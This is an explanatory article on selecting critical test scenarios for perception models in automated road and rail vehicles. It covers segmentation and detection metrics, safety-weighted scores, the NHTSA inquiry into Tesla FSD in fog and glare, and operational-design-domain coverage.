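# Selecting critical test scenarios for perception models in safety-critical systems

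## What perception models do and why average test scores can mislead

A perception model is a learned program that turns data from a camera or another sensor into a description of the surroundings. Automated cars and trains depend on such models to find the road or track and anything on it. Engineers train the model on images in which people have marked the correct answers, known as the ground truth, then test it on other images marked the same way. The result is usually a single score averaged over the whole test set, which can look good even if the model fails in fog, at night or on distant pedestrians. Selecting critical test scenarios means deliberately looking for such conditions, especially those in which a failure could hurt someone.

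In a car, the perception model sits between the sensors and the software that plans the path. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes a typical system in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception software merges this data into a "world model", usually a list of the road users and other movable objects nearby. The list can contain errors in an object's state, such as its speed, or in its class, such as labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist. It can also omit an object entirely, in which case the planning software will not brake for it.

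The examples throughout are railway track segmentation and pedestrian detection. A track segmentation model takes an image from a forward-facing camera and assigns each pixel a class, such as track, road or person, which engineers call semantic segmentation. RailSem19, a public dataset for this task, contains 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. A pedestrian detection model draws rectangular boxes around what it identifies as people and gives each box a confidence score.

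### Measuring the errors

The standard measure for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the true and predicted regions share divided by the area they cover together. If 100 pixels in an image show track and the model marks 90 pixels as track, 70 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 100 + 90 − 70 = 120 pixels. The IoU is then 70/120, or 58.3%.

IoU is a much better measure than the percentage of pixels labelled correctly, though it seems harsh for a model that found 70% of the track. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels. The model got 50 wrong (30 track pixels missed and 20 others wrongly marked as track), so 99.5% are correct. A model that never marked any track would still get 99% correct, because so little of the image is track, but its IoU would be zero.

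However, IoU weights all pixels equally, even though some matter more for the train's safety. The score would be 58.3% if the 30 missed pixels were a ragged edge along the nearest rail, which would probably matter little. It would be the same if they were all of the distant track, where a few pixels represent the stretch in which the train would have to stop.

Most datasets have many classes, and engineers usually report the mean IoU over all of them (mIoU), which is already one layer of averaging. A model with an IoU of 95% on sky, 85% on vegetation and 30% on people has an mIoU of 70%, and a reader can't tell from that figure which class is weak.

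For pedestrian detection, it is more natural to count people. A false negative is a real object that the model missed, and a false positive is a detection where no such object exists or one in the wrong place. The false negative rate, also called the miss rate, is the number of missed objects divided by the number of real ones. If a test set contains 2,000 pedestrians and the model misses 60, the rate is 3%. A box rarely fits a person exactly, so counting misses requires a convention. Often a detection counts only if its box and the true box have an IoU of at least 50%.

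The false positive rate is the share of cases without the object in which the model reports the object anyway. It is easy to compute when the model answers a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it contains a stop sign. It is harder to compute when the model draws boxes around objects, because an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent, so engineers often count false detections per image instead.

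Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the system accepts detections at a lower confidence score, it detects more real pedestrians but also more phantom ones, which can make a car brake hard for nothing. Which error matters more depends on the function. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, scored a stop-sign recogniser by its false negative rate, reasoning that a missed sign may cause a worse accident than an imaginary one.

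### Conditions, scenarios and slices

None of these numbers means much without the conditions in which it was measured. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. The commonly used definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International, and includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A metro that runs only in lit tunnels has a much narrower ODD than a regional train that runs in the open all year, through snow, fog and low sun.

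A system whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes fog may still encounter it. The system must then recognise that it has left its domain, and stop or hand over to a person in time.

Much of the literature on automated driving, including work by Hoss and colleagues, uses "scenario" to mean a sequence of scenes over time. For a model that works on one image at a time, it is more useful to define a scenario loosely, as a combination of operating conditions and scene content, such as fog, dusk and a person beside the track. Sahu and Carlan call a scenario critical if poor performance in it would violate a safety goal of the whole system, though other writers use "critical" differently.

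A slice is the corresponding subset of the data, whose members share a property that a person can describe, such as "pedestrians at night". Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 pedestrians in the earlier example were in the dark, and that 40 of the 60 misses were among them. The miss rate is then 20% at night and about 1.1% by day (20 of 1,800), so the overall rate of 3% is a poor estimate of either.

### How an average hides a weakness

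Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 100 of which show fog. A model fails on 2% of the clear images and 40% of the foggy ones, where failing might mean overlooking at least one person. It therefore fails on 198 clear images and 40 foggy ones, a total of 238, so its average failure rate is 2.38%. The table compares this model, A, with two variants.

| Model | Failure rate, clear | Failure rate, fog | Total failures | Average |
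|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 238 | 2.38% |
| B | 2% | 100% | 298 | 2.98% |
| C | 3% | 5% | 302 | 3.02% |

Model B fails on every foggy image, yet its average failure rate is under 3%. Model C is eight times as reliable as A in fog but has the worst average of the three. A team that chose by average would pick A, and would even prefer B to C.

If fog makes up 1% of operation, 2.38% is a fair estimate of how often model A fails per image, and for some purposes that is the right figure to use. But failures in fog are clustered in time. A train that enters a fog bank stays in it for minutes, and during those minutes model A's failure rate is 40%. Errors on successive images are also likely to have the same cause, so the model may make the same error on the next image.

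In a small experiment, Sahu and Carlan trained a track segmentation model on 4,200 RailSem19 images and measured an mIoU of 57.68% on 1,000 others, whose weather labels covered sun, rain and cloud but not fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the mIoU fell to 43.87%. If only 1% of the images had been foggy, the same weakness would have lowered the overall score by about 0.14 points, to about 57.5%, and few people would investigate such a small drop. These figures are approximate because mIoU is not a simple average over images. Artificial fog may not match real fog closely, but a weakness in real fog would also have little effect on the overall score if few test images were foggy.

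### Why nobody can test everything

The obvious remedy, testing all conditions, is impractical because there are too many of them. The number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, so it is fairer to count conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or no rain and tunnel or no tunnel, give 1,048,576 combinations. At 100 images for each combination, the test set would need more than 100 million images, every one with its ground truth. Sahu and Carlan call testing on datasets of this kind infeasible.

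Simulation helps only partly. Hoss and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that real-world tests remained crucial because sensor hardware interacts with the environment in ways that are hard to reproduce. Simulators have improved since, but a simulated image is still only as accurate as the simulator's model of the lens, the light and the weather.

More fundamentally, nobody can write the full list of conditions. An engineer can check each function of ordinary software against a specification, but no one has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is largely why engineers use learned models to recognize pedestrians. Hoss and colleagues report the view that a perception system cannot be fully specified except through the choice of a training set, and that testing it is therefore generally incomplete.

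Random sampling does not solve this problem. A random sample of what the vehicle encounters in service tends to contain conditions about as often as they occur in operation, so rare conditions are also rare in the sample. Combinations of them are rarer still. Suppose 1% of images show fog, 10% were taken at night and 5% contain a pedestrian, and assume for simplicity that these are independent, although in practice they are not. Then one image in 20,000 shows a pedestrian in fog at night. A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing none. To expect 100 such images, a team would have to collect and label two million.

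So engineers have to choose, and they need two kinds of metrics to do it. Data-quality metrics describe the dataset, such as how many images show fog, which combinations of conditions are present, and how accurate the labels are. Performance metrics, such as mIoU and the false negative rate, describe the model's results on that dataset. A 1% miss rate on a test set without fog is no evidence of how the model performs in fog, and neither is a set of 5,000 well-labelled fog images until the model has been tested on them. In the track experiment, checking the weather labels revealed that fog was missing, but only a new mIoU measurement could show that the gap mattered.

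### Glare, fog and dust: the Tesla inquiry

Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been examining crashes in poor visibility that involved Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras no longer work well enough and warn the driver.

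NHTSA started with four reported crashes and had identified nine, one of them fatal, by the time it closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. In the fatal crash, a 2021 Model Y struck a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system in the crashes under review either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes involving false negatives, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also claimed that a newer way of processing camera data removes the problem of glare, and NHTSA has asked for the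 tests behind that claim.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its opening summary, issued under the same title, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for review. This stage is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but it does not mean NHTSA has found a defect.

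The case is good evidence that glare and airborne dust can matter on real roads, but weaker evidence about testing. NHTSA's published summaries do not include Tesla's test scores for each condition, so we can only guess whether a reassuring average misled the company. The summaries also do not give the distance that these cars drove in fog or glare, so we cannot calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

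The regulator's next questions are closely related to the distinction between the two sorts of metric. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how large the training, validation and test datasets were for two versions of the visibility failsafe, and how many examples in each showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It then asks for the counts of true and false positives and negatives. It also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the density of the fog or the range of visibility where Tesla knows it, since "fog" can mean anything from haze to almost no visibility. NHTSA also asks about trade-offs, in particular whether changes to reduce false braking altered the number of real hazards that the system missed.

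Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. The analysis was apparently still open in mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as current.

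## What makes a test scenario critical

Engineers call a scenario "critical" for at least four different reasons: it is rare, it is hard for the model, the traffic in it is dangerous no matter who is driving, or a perception error in it would cause harm. Fog, glare and dust, for example, make an image harder to interpret, but a mistake on such an image does not necessarily hurt anyone. According to a literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), most studies never explicitly define "critical" and only state what they measure instead.

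### Four properties that can come apart

| Case | Rare? | Hard for the model? | Dangerous as traffic? | Would an error cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind a fence, in fog | Yes | Yes | No | Not while the fence separates them from the road |
| Child steps onto the road on a clear day | Fairly | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Track edge misplaced 5 m ahead of a train | No | No | No | Probably not |
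| Track edge misplaced 200 m ahead | No | Often | Only if someone is on or near the track | Yes, if it hides that person |

In the first row, fog lowers the contrast and the fence breaks up the pedestrian's outline, so a model could easily miss the pedestrian. Even then, the car would drive past safely.

Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The child is easy to see, but the time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed) is only 1.4 seconds. Emergency braking takes about 12.5 metres, which leaves 7.5 metres, or half a second, for everything that has to happen before the car starts to brake. A model that detects nearly every child in clear weather can still cause a death here if it detects this one a second late.

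For the track edge, suppose a train is travelling at 60 km/h and can brake at 0.8 m/s², so it needs about 174 metres to stop. It will reach a point 5 metres ahead in 0.3 seconds, and it can neither stop nor steer in that time. At 200 metres, a pixel covers 40 times the width it covers at 5 metres, so an error of a few pixels can make a person on the track appear to be outside it. That leaves about 26 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to correct the error before the train must brake. At 100 km/h, the stopping distance would be about 480 metres, so correcting the error at 200 metres could reduce the speed of the impact but not prevent it.

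The danger of a traffic situation can also differ from the harm a perception error would cause in it. A car with an empty motorway ahead and a lorry close behind is fairly safe until the model falsely detects a pedestrian and the car brakes hard.

The term "corner case" mixes several of these properties. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues) cites an early definition for automated driving: an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location. The paper uses a taxonomy with three kinds of corner case: sensor problems, such as overexposure; unusual content in a single image, such as unfamiliar weather, an unknown object, or a familiar object in an unusual place or number; and behaviour that is visible only across a sequence of images. One of the paper's test images shows a ship in the background of a street scene, which is unusual but does not endanger the car.

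### Measuring danger in traffic

Time to collision, which dates from 1972, is the most common measure of traffic danger. It works poorly for pedestrians because it is finite only for objects already on a collision course. A child standing at the kerb has no finite time to collision until they step into the road.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) compares several measures of criticality on simulated accidents. Time to collision flagged only 2.9% of the critical pedestrians, but 99% of the pedestrians it flagged were critical. Time to accident, a related measure, flagged 97% of the critical pedestrians, but only 9% of the pedestrians it flagged were critical. The paper's own measure, based on where a pedestrian could walk next, flagged 45% of the critical pedestrians, and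 96% of the pedestrians it flagged were critical.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as critical. The researchers note that no standard definition exists, so they wrote two labelling rules. The first labels an object critical only if time to collision and two other measures all flag it, so time to collision cannot miss any object labelled under that rule. The 2.9% must therefore come mainly from the second rule, which labels a pedestrian critical if they could reach the car's path by walking in any direction. The new measure uses much the same idea, so the comparison favours it.

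### What Sahu and Carlan's definition requires

Sahu and Carlan's definition, on which poor performance must break a safety goal of the whole system, picks out the last of the four properties. Nobody can establish that from the images and the model's output alone. In the train example, an engineer would need to know:

- the safety goal, such as never hitting a person on the track at more than a given speed
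- the train's speed and braking rate
- whether another sensor would detect the person anyway
- what the control software does with the track mask (if it traces the track forward from the nearest pixels, the error at 5 metres may matter after all)
- how long the error lasts: at ten images per second, the train moves 1.7 metres per image, so it can afford one bad image but not twenty in a row.

Other researchers have formalised parts of this list. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as relevant to safety if and only if it changes a safety decision made by the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, so a false alarm in a neighbouring lane may not count. *The missing link* (2021) includes duration by pairing a traffic situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a hazardous action in it. In its example, a car starts to turn across the path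 of an oncoming vehicle because the model has missed that vehicle or misjudged its position or speed.

Sahu and Carlan's procedure presupposes system-level safety requirements, from which engineers derive target values for each metric. Their experiments leave out this step. Sahu and Carlan conclude that the new test images contain critical data because the model's score fell. The fall in mIoU under artificial fog is good evidence that fog is hard for their track model. To show that fog is critical, they would also have needed to know where in the images the extra errors occurred and how a train would have responded to them.

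### Weighting wrong pixels

A cheaper approach is to keep the familiar scores but make some errors count for more. Breitenstein and colleagues do this with a relevance-weighted IoU. For a given class,

IoUw = TP / (TP + Σ w(i))

where TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigned to the class, and the sum runs over every wrong pixel i, whether missed or phantom. If every weight w(i) is 1, this is the ordinary IoU. The weight combines N criteria:

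w(i) = (1/N) × Σ λn ωn(i)

Here ωn(i) is the pixel's score on criterion n, from 0 to 2, and λn sets how much that criterion counts. The λ values average 2, so a pixel that scores ½ on every criterion has a weight of 1. The five criteria are the number of people nearby, the model's uncertainty, how unusual the predicted class is in that part of the image, the time to collision, and the severity of the particular confusion, which is highest when the model mistakes a person for road.

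Suppose an image contains 200 person pixels, and two models each find 160 of them with no phantom pixels. Model P misses 40 pixels around the outlines of adults on the pavement. Model Q misses a block 4 pixels wide and 10 tall, which is the whole of a child on the road. Both have an IoU of 160/200, or 80%. Now apply two criteria, time to collision and cost of confusion, with λ = 2 for each, so that the weight is simply the sum of the two scores. If the outline pixels score 0.25 on each criterion and the child's pixels score 1.5, the weights are 0.5 and 3:

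| Model | Missed pixels | IoU | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40, on outlines | 80% | 160 / (160 + 20) = 88.9% |
| Q | 40, the whole child | 80% | 160 / (160 + 120) = 57.1% |

Breitenstein and colleagues ran a similar check on a real image by changing part of a person to "road" in the model's output. The mIoU was 60.67%, close to the average image's 61.47%, while the weighted mIoU was 56.03%. Weighting barely changed the score (80.23% against 80.35%) over the whole validation set of Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. On a small set of corner cases, it lowered the score from 74.12% to 72.33%. They also ranked types of corner case by this drop, but the ranking is weak evidence because they had only three hand-picked images of each type.

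More seriously, two of the five criteria have little to do with consequences. Model uncertainty is a sign of difficulty, and an unusual location is a kind of rarity. The uncertainty criterion also gives less weight to confident errors. A confident miss of a pedestrian is just as dangerous as an uncertain one, and may be harder for the rest of the system to catch.

### Where the errors lie and whether they cluster

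Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, return a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for each image. They reason that one wrong pixel hardly matters, since with their example lens it covers less than a centimetre at a distance of 50 metres, whereas a dense cluster could be a person. Their method has three steps:

1. Discard errors outside a critical region of the image, such as the area in front of the car.
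2. Discard errors on the edge of an object if the model chose the class on the other side of that edge.
3. Slide a square window of k × k pixels over the image. If the number of remaining errors in the window divided by k² reaches a threshold α, the image is unsafe.

The third step has to cover larger windows too, because errors that are sparse in every small window can still exceed the threshold in a larger one.

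In the example above, all of model P's errors are on outlines, so they are removed. Removing a one-pixel border from the child in model Q's image leaves a block of 2 × 8 wrong pixels. A 4 × 4 window over that block contains 8 errors out of 16, a density of 0.5, so with α = 0.5 the image is unsafe. Cheng and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in two Cityscapes images, which illustrate the method but do not validate it. The model labelled 86% of pixels correctly in one image and 84% in the other, but only the image with 86% was unsafe.

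The method can overlook a model's failure to detect small figures. A child two pixels wide consists entirely of edge, so the second step would discard a complete miss. With the example lens, a person half a metre wide and 300 metres away is nine pixels wide. The smallest window in the experiment was 20 × 20 pixels, with α = 0.5. That person would fill at most 180 of the window's 400 pixels, so the image would pass even if the model missed them completely. This hardly matters for a car in a city, but it matters for a train, which needs about 310 metres to stop from 80 km/h if it brakes at 0.8 m/s². Cheng and colleagues suggest oblong windows for thin objects, which would help if the windows were narrow enough.

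### Weighting missed people and vehicles

In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) sorted the pedestrians in 50 synthetic street images by whether a car travelling at up to 50 km/h could reach them while braking. The model completely missed 244 of the 893 pedestrians, or 27%. In the largest zone, which extends 50 metres ahead, it missed 15 of 305, or 4.9%. In the smallest, which extends 12.5 metres, it missed one of 32. Most of the misses were therefore harmless at that moment, but a person outside the zones may be inside them a few seconds later.

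EPSM, a metric from December 2025, replaces such zones with a continuous score. In Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, each object has a weight W = C × I, where C is its criticality and I is the severity of a collision with it. For a vehicle on a collision course,

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

with the time to collision, TTC, in seconds. This gives about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Similar scores cover near misses and vehicles behind the car, and C is the largest of them. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so C is 1 for any pedestrian closer than the distance they would cover in 4 seconds, about 5 to 6 metres at walking pace.

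Severity comes from models fitted to accident data. For a pedestrian of age A hit at speed V, the probability of serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 V² + 0.0286 A

EPSM converts P to a severity between 0 and 0.8, and a similar formula for fatal injury takes over once death is more likely than not. The score for object detection is then

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

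where the w are the objects' weights and the c their criticalities. The worst case counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the next worst four times. Correctly detected objects must add nothing to the numerator, since perfect detection scores 1.

Suppose the model misses a 40-year-old pedestrian with C = 1 and no other object is critical. At 50 km/h (taking V in km/h), P is 0.80 and I is 0.64, so S is 0.36, however many other objects the model detected. At 30 km/h, P is 0.34, I is about 0.27 and S is 0.73. On EPSM's scale, scores from 0.6 to 0.8 are "good, low risk of bodywork damage", which is a poor description of a one-in-three chance of seriously injuring someone.

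A separate score covers lane detection, and EPSM combines the two in a way that keeps the result close to the worse one:

S combined = 1 − [((1 − S object)⁵ + (1 − S lane)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

It then adjusts the result for interactions, such as a missed object inside a wrongly detected lane.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accident scenarios, using detections from a statistical model of sensor errors rather than a trained perception model. The average F1-score, which combines the share of real objects detected with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.974, while the average object score was 0.697 and the average combined score 0.552. In one scenario, the detections never included a car approaching from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as that car came closer, while the F1-score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The test shows that the formula behaves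 as intended, but not that a low score predicts real crashes.

### Do the weights assume too much?

All of these metrics depend on assumptions about the vehicle, so their weights could be wrong for a different one. Breitenstein and colleagues assume a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 metres. Brüggemann and colleagues assume the same top speed, but their largest zone ends at 50 metres, and they call their zones placeholders for properly researched ones. Only the first scheme would therefore count a pedestrian 55 metres ahead as relevant. The problem is worse for trains, because weights that increase towards the camera are nearly the opposite of what the track-edge example requires.

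Whether a scenario is critical depends as much on the planner as on the brakes. Cheng and colleagues' rule on edges is only reasonable if the planner leaves a wide enough buffer around every object. *SAFERad* (2025) scores radar points by multiplying terms for speed, driving path and time to collision, so any point outside the assumed path scores zero, however fast it is moving. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by having each planner define its own required action, so the parts of the image that matter change with the planner.

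One reply is that an unweighted score also rests on an assumption, an unstated one, that every pixel or every pedestrian is equally important, which is not true for any vehicle. When a weighted score uses a stated braking distance, engineers can at least inspect that distance and recompute the score with a different one.

Another approach is to use the real planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one such metric, which measures how far the planned trajectory changes when the planner receives the model's detections instead of the true objects. The result holds only for that planner. Hoss and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a formal abstraction of a planner, but when they wrote in 2021, it seemed to have been studied mostly in theory.

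The more convincing way to defend a simple metric is to test it against collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) derives its metric from simple geometric constraints that need no access to the planner, then compares it with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what it meets next. If a simple metric tracks the collision rate across several planners, its assumptions are probably good enough for choosing test cases. Showing that a particular train is safe would still require data on its braking distances and its control software.

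### Which order of criticality is useful for testing

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that testers can run just the most critical scenarios and infer the results of the rest, but only for some systems and only if the scenarios are ranked correctly by criticality. Their argument is about complete autopilots rather than perception models.

Many test generators look for collisions or short times to collision. This produces situations that no driver could survive, in which it is unfair to fail the autopilot. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents from one such generator, AV-Fuzzer, in which 151 were attributed to the other vehicles. Tests that are too easy can make the autopilot look safer than it is. For example, if two cars approach a merge at the same speed and a collision requires both to be within 5 metres of the merge point,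 a car that starts more than 10 metres nearer or farther than the other will pass the test even if it never detects the other car.

They propose ordering tests by the safe options that remain. For two tests on the same road layout,

test B is at least as critical as test A if Safe(B) ⊆ Safe(A)

where Safe is the set of all ways of driving through the test safely. In the merge, making the approaching car faster or bringing the vehicle in front to a standstill shrinks this set. The most useful tests lie just before it becomes empty. Beyond that point, a collision says nothing about the quality of the autopilot.

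Even with this order, a system that passes a hard test may fail an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots in four types of scenario. Five of them passed a test but failed a less critical one in at least one scenario type, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. These five included all four end-to-end autopilots, which rely on learned models throughout.

Both points probably apply to perception models too. If the car could not have stopped for the child even with perfect perception, the collision is not evidence against the model. And a model that finds a pedestrian in dense fog may still miss one in light fog, so engineers cannot skip the easier images just because the model passed the hardest ones.

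## Measuring how much of the operating domain a test set covers

A model can pass a hard image and fail an easier one, so engineers need to know which conditions their test set contains. They can measure this as coverage, the percentage of the required combinations of operating conditions that appear in the data. To calculate it, they describe the operational design domain (ODD), divide it into categories, and label every image with those categories. They then count the combinations that appear, which is easier than the earlier steps.

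### From a description to categories

An ODD description is usually a taxonomy, a tree of terms that runs from the general, such as weather, to the specific, such as light rain. The standard ISO 34503 provides one for road vehicles. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents into stationary elements (road type, permanent signs), transient elements (weather, light, traffic) and moving elements (pedestrians). A team working on trains could probably reuse the branches for weather and light but would need its own for points, platforms and level crossings.

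Next, the team divides each condition into a small number of values, such as dry, rain and fog for weather. Continuous conditions need cut-offs, and a poor choice can hide a gap in the test set. Suppose the team counts any visibility below 1,000 metres as fog. Visibility of 900 metres makes little difference to a train that needs 174 metres to stop, whereas visibility of 90 metres hides anyone in the far half of that distance. Images taken in either would be labelled "fog", so a test set could appear to cover fog while containing only images in which the fog makes little difference.

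Some combinations cannot occur, such as low sun dazzling the camera at night. The team records these as constraints, because otherwise no test set could reach 100% coverage.

### Deriving the domain from recordings

Experts normally write the ODD early in development, when they may know little about how conditions combine in practice. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recordings instead. Each recorded set of parameters, such as speeds and distances, becomes a point. A bell-shaped function αᵢ around each point falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, and the degree to which a new condition x belongs to the ODD is

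α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If only two recorded points are near x and they contribute 0.6 and 0.5, α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that a chosen share of held-back recordings, such as 10%, falls outside.

The method was tested on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs were known. More than 99% of the validation samples that the derived ODD included were also in the true one. However, at the 10% threshold, the derived ODD included only 59% of the samples in the true ODD for one system and 46% for the other, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. Similarly, an ODD derived from railway recordings made in summer would leave out snow.

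Christensen and colleagues also warn that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If a team derives its ODD from the same recordings that supply its test images, the coverage figure will be high even if the recordings lack important conditions. The method is more useful for checking an ODD written by experts, because a recorded condition outside that ODD may be one they forgot.

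### Who or what labels the images

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption behind every such figure, that the dataset is labelled for each operating condition. These labels show which scenario an image belongs to. People can add them by hand. Time stamps, maps and weather records supply some of them with little effort, though a weather station 20 kilometres away may miss a fog bank. For simulated images, the settings that produced them serve as labels.

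Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text, are a newer option. Ünal and colleagues collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts from the ODD taxonomy and related work. They measured recall, here the share of images for which the model named the right concept. GPT-4o's recall was 40% when the prompt listed all the concepts. It rose to 73% with separate prompts for signs, markings, scenery, weather, and conditions such as illegible signs. Each of these five prompts included definitions and instructions to reason in steps. Asking the model to re-examine its first answers lowered recall to 36%. With the best prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, while Molmo-72B, the weakest of the four models tested, reached 45%.

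Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car that must recognise by itself when it has left its ODD, but good enough for offline work under human oversight. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Most of the images show daytime scenes, so the results may not hold at night.

For coverage, a labeller's false positives matter more than its recall. When it misses fog, the coverage figure comes out too low and the team collects more images of a kind it already has, but when it reports fog that isn't there, it hides a gap in the test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 night images, none with fog, and the labeller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting fog in each. There is a 63% chance that it labels at least one image as foggy, and one is enough for "fog at night" to count as covered.

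The 2,320 images cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because each is labeled only with its main concept. In a second test, on street scenes from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, 18% of the elements GPT-4o reported were wrong, as were 29% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro reported. A person should therefore check at least the images that are the only example of a combination.

### Calculating the figure

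Suppose a railway team has three conditions and five labelled images:

| Image | Weather | Light | Low sun in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Day | No |
| 3 | Rain | Night | No |
| 4 | Dry | Dusk | Yes |
| 5 | Fog | Day | No |

The team assumes that low sun occurs only in dry weather and never at night. This leaves 11 of the 18 full combinations. The five images show four of these 11, so coverage of full combinations is 36.4%. But every value in the table headings appears at least once, so coverage of single values is 100%.

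Pair coverage lies between these extremes. The images contain four of the nine possible pairs of weather and light, all four pairs of weather and low sun, and three of the five pairs of light and low sun. In total, they cover 11 of 18 pairs, or 61.1%.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, call this k-projection coverage, where k is the number of conditions considered together. Their general definition also lets the team require more than one image of a combination:

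coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

Both sums run over every possible combination c of k values from k different conditions. n(c) is the number of images that show c, and w(c) is the number required, normally the product of weights that experts assign to the individual values. The minimum stops a surplus of sunny images from making up for a shortage of foggy ones.

If fog has a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1, each of the four pairs that include fog requires three images. The denominator rises from 18 to 26. The numerator is still 11, because there is only one foggy image, so coverage falls to 42.3%.

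Software testers have long used the same idea under the name t-way combinatorial coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus et al., 2022) defines it as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in the data. This is k-projection coverage with t = k and every weight equal to 1.

The case for small values of t comes from ordinary software. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) reports that most faults in such software involve interactions between two, three or four components. This finding does not necessarily apply to neural networks, which may respond to many more features of an image at once.

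The practical case is stronger. With 20 conditions of three values each and no constraints, there are:

- 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full combinations
- 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs, since there are 190 ways to choose two conditions
- 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples, since there are 1,140 ways to choose three.

Cheng and colleagues use this example too, but they give 10,260 for the triples. That is 1,140 × 9, so they seem to have counted nine combinations for each choice of three conditions instead of 27. The error does not affect their argument, since the correct count of 30,780 is still tiny compared with 3.5 billion.

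### Turning gaps into requests for data

The missing combinations show which images the team needs. In the railway example, the missing pairs are dry weather at night, rain by day, rain at dusk, fog at dusk, fog at night, low sun by day, and dusk without low sun. An image of rain at dusk without low sun would fill two of these gaps and raise coverage to 72.2%. Six well-chosen images would fill all seven gaps.

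Cheng and colleagues automated this choice. Their program assigns a yes-or-no variable to each value of each condition and to each gap, and finds the new combination of values that fills the most gaps. They then produce a matching image in a simulator, add it to the dataset and repeat.

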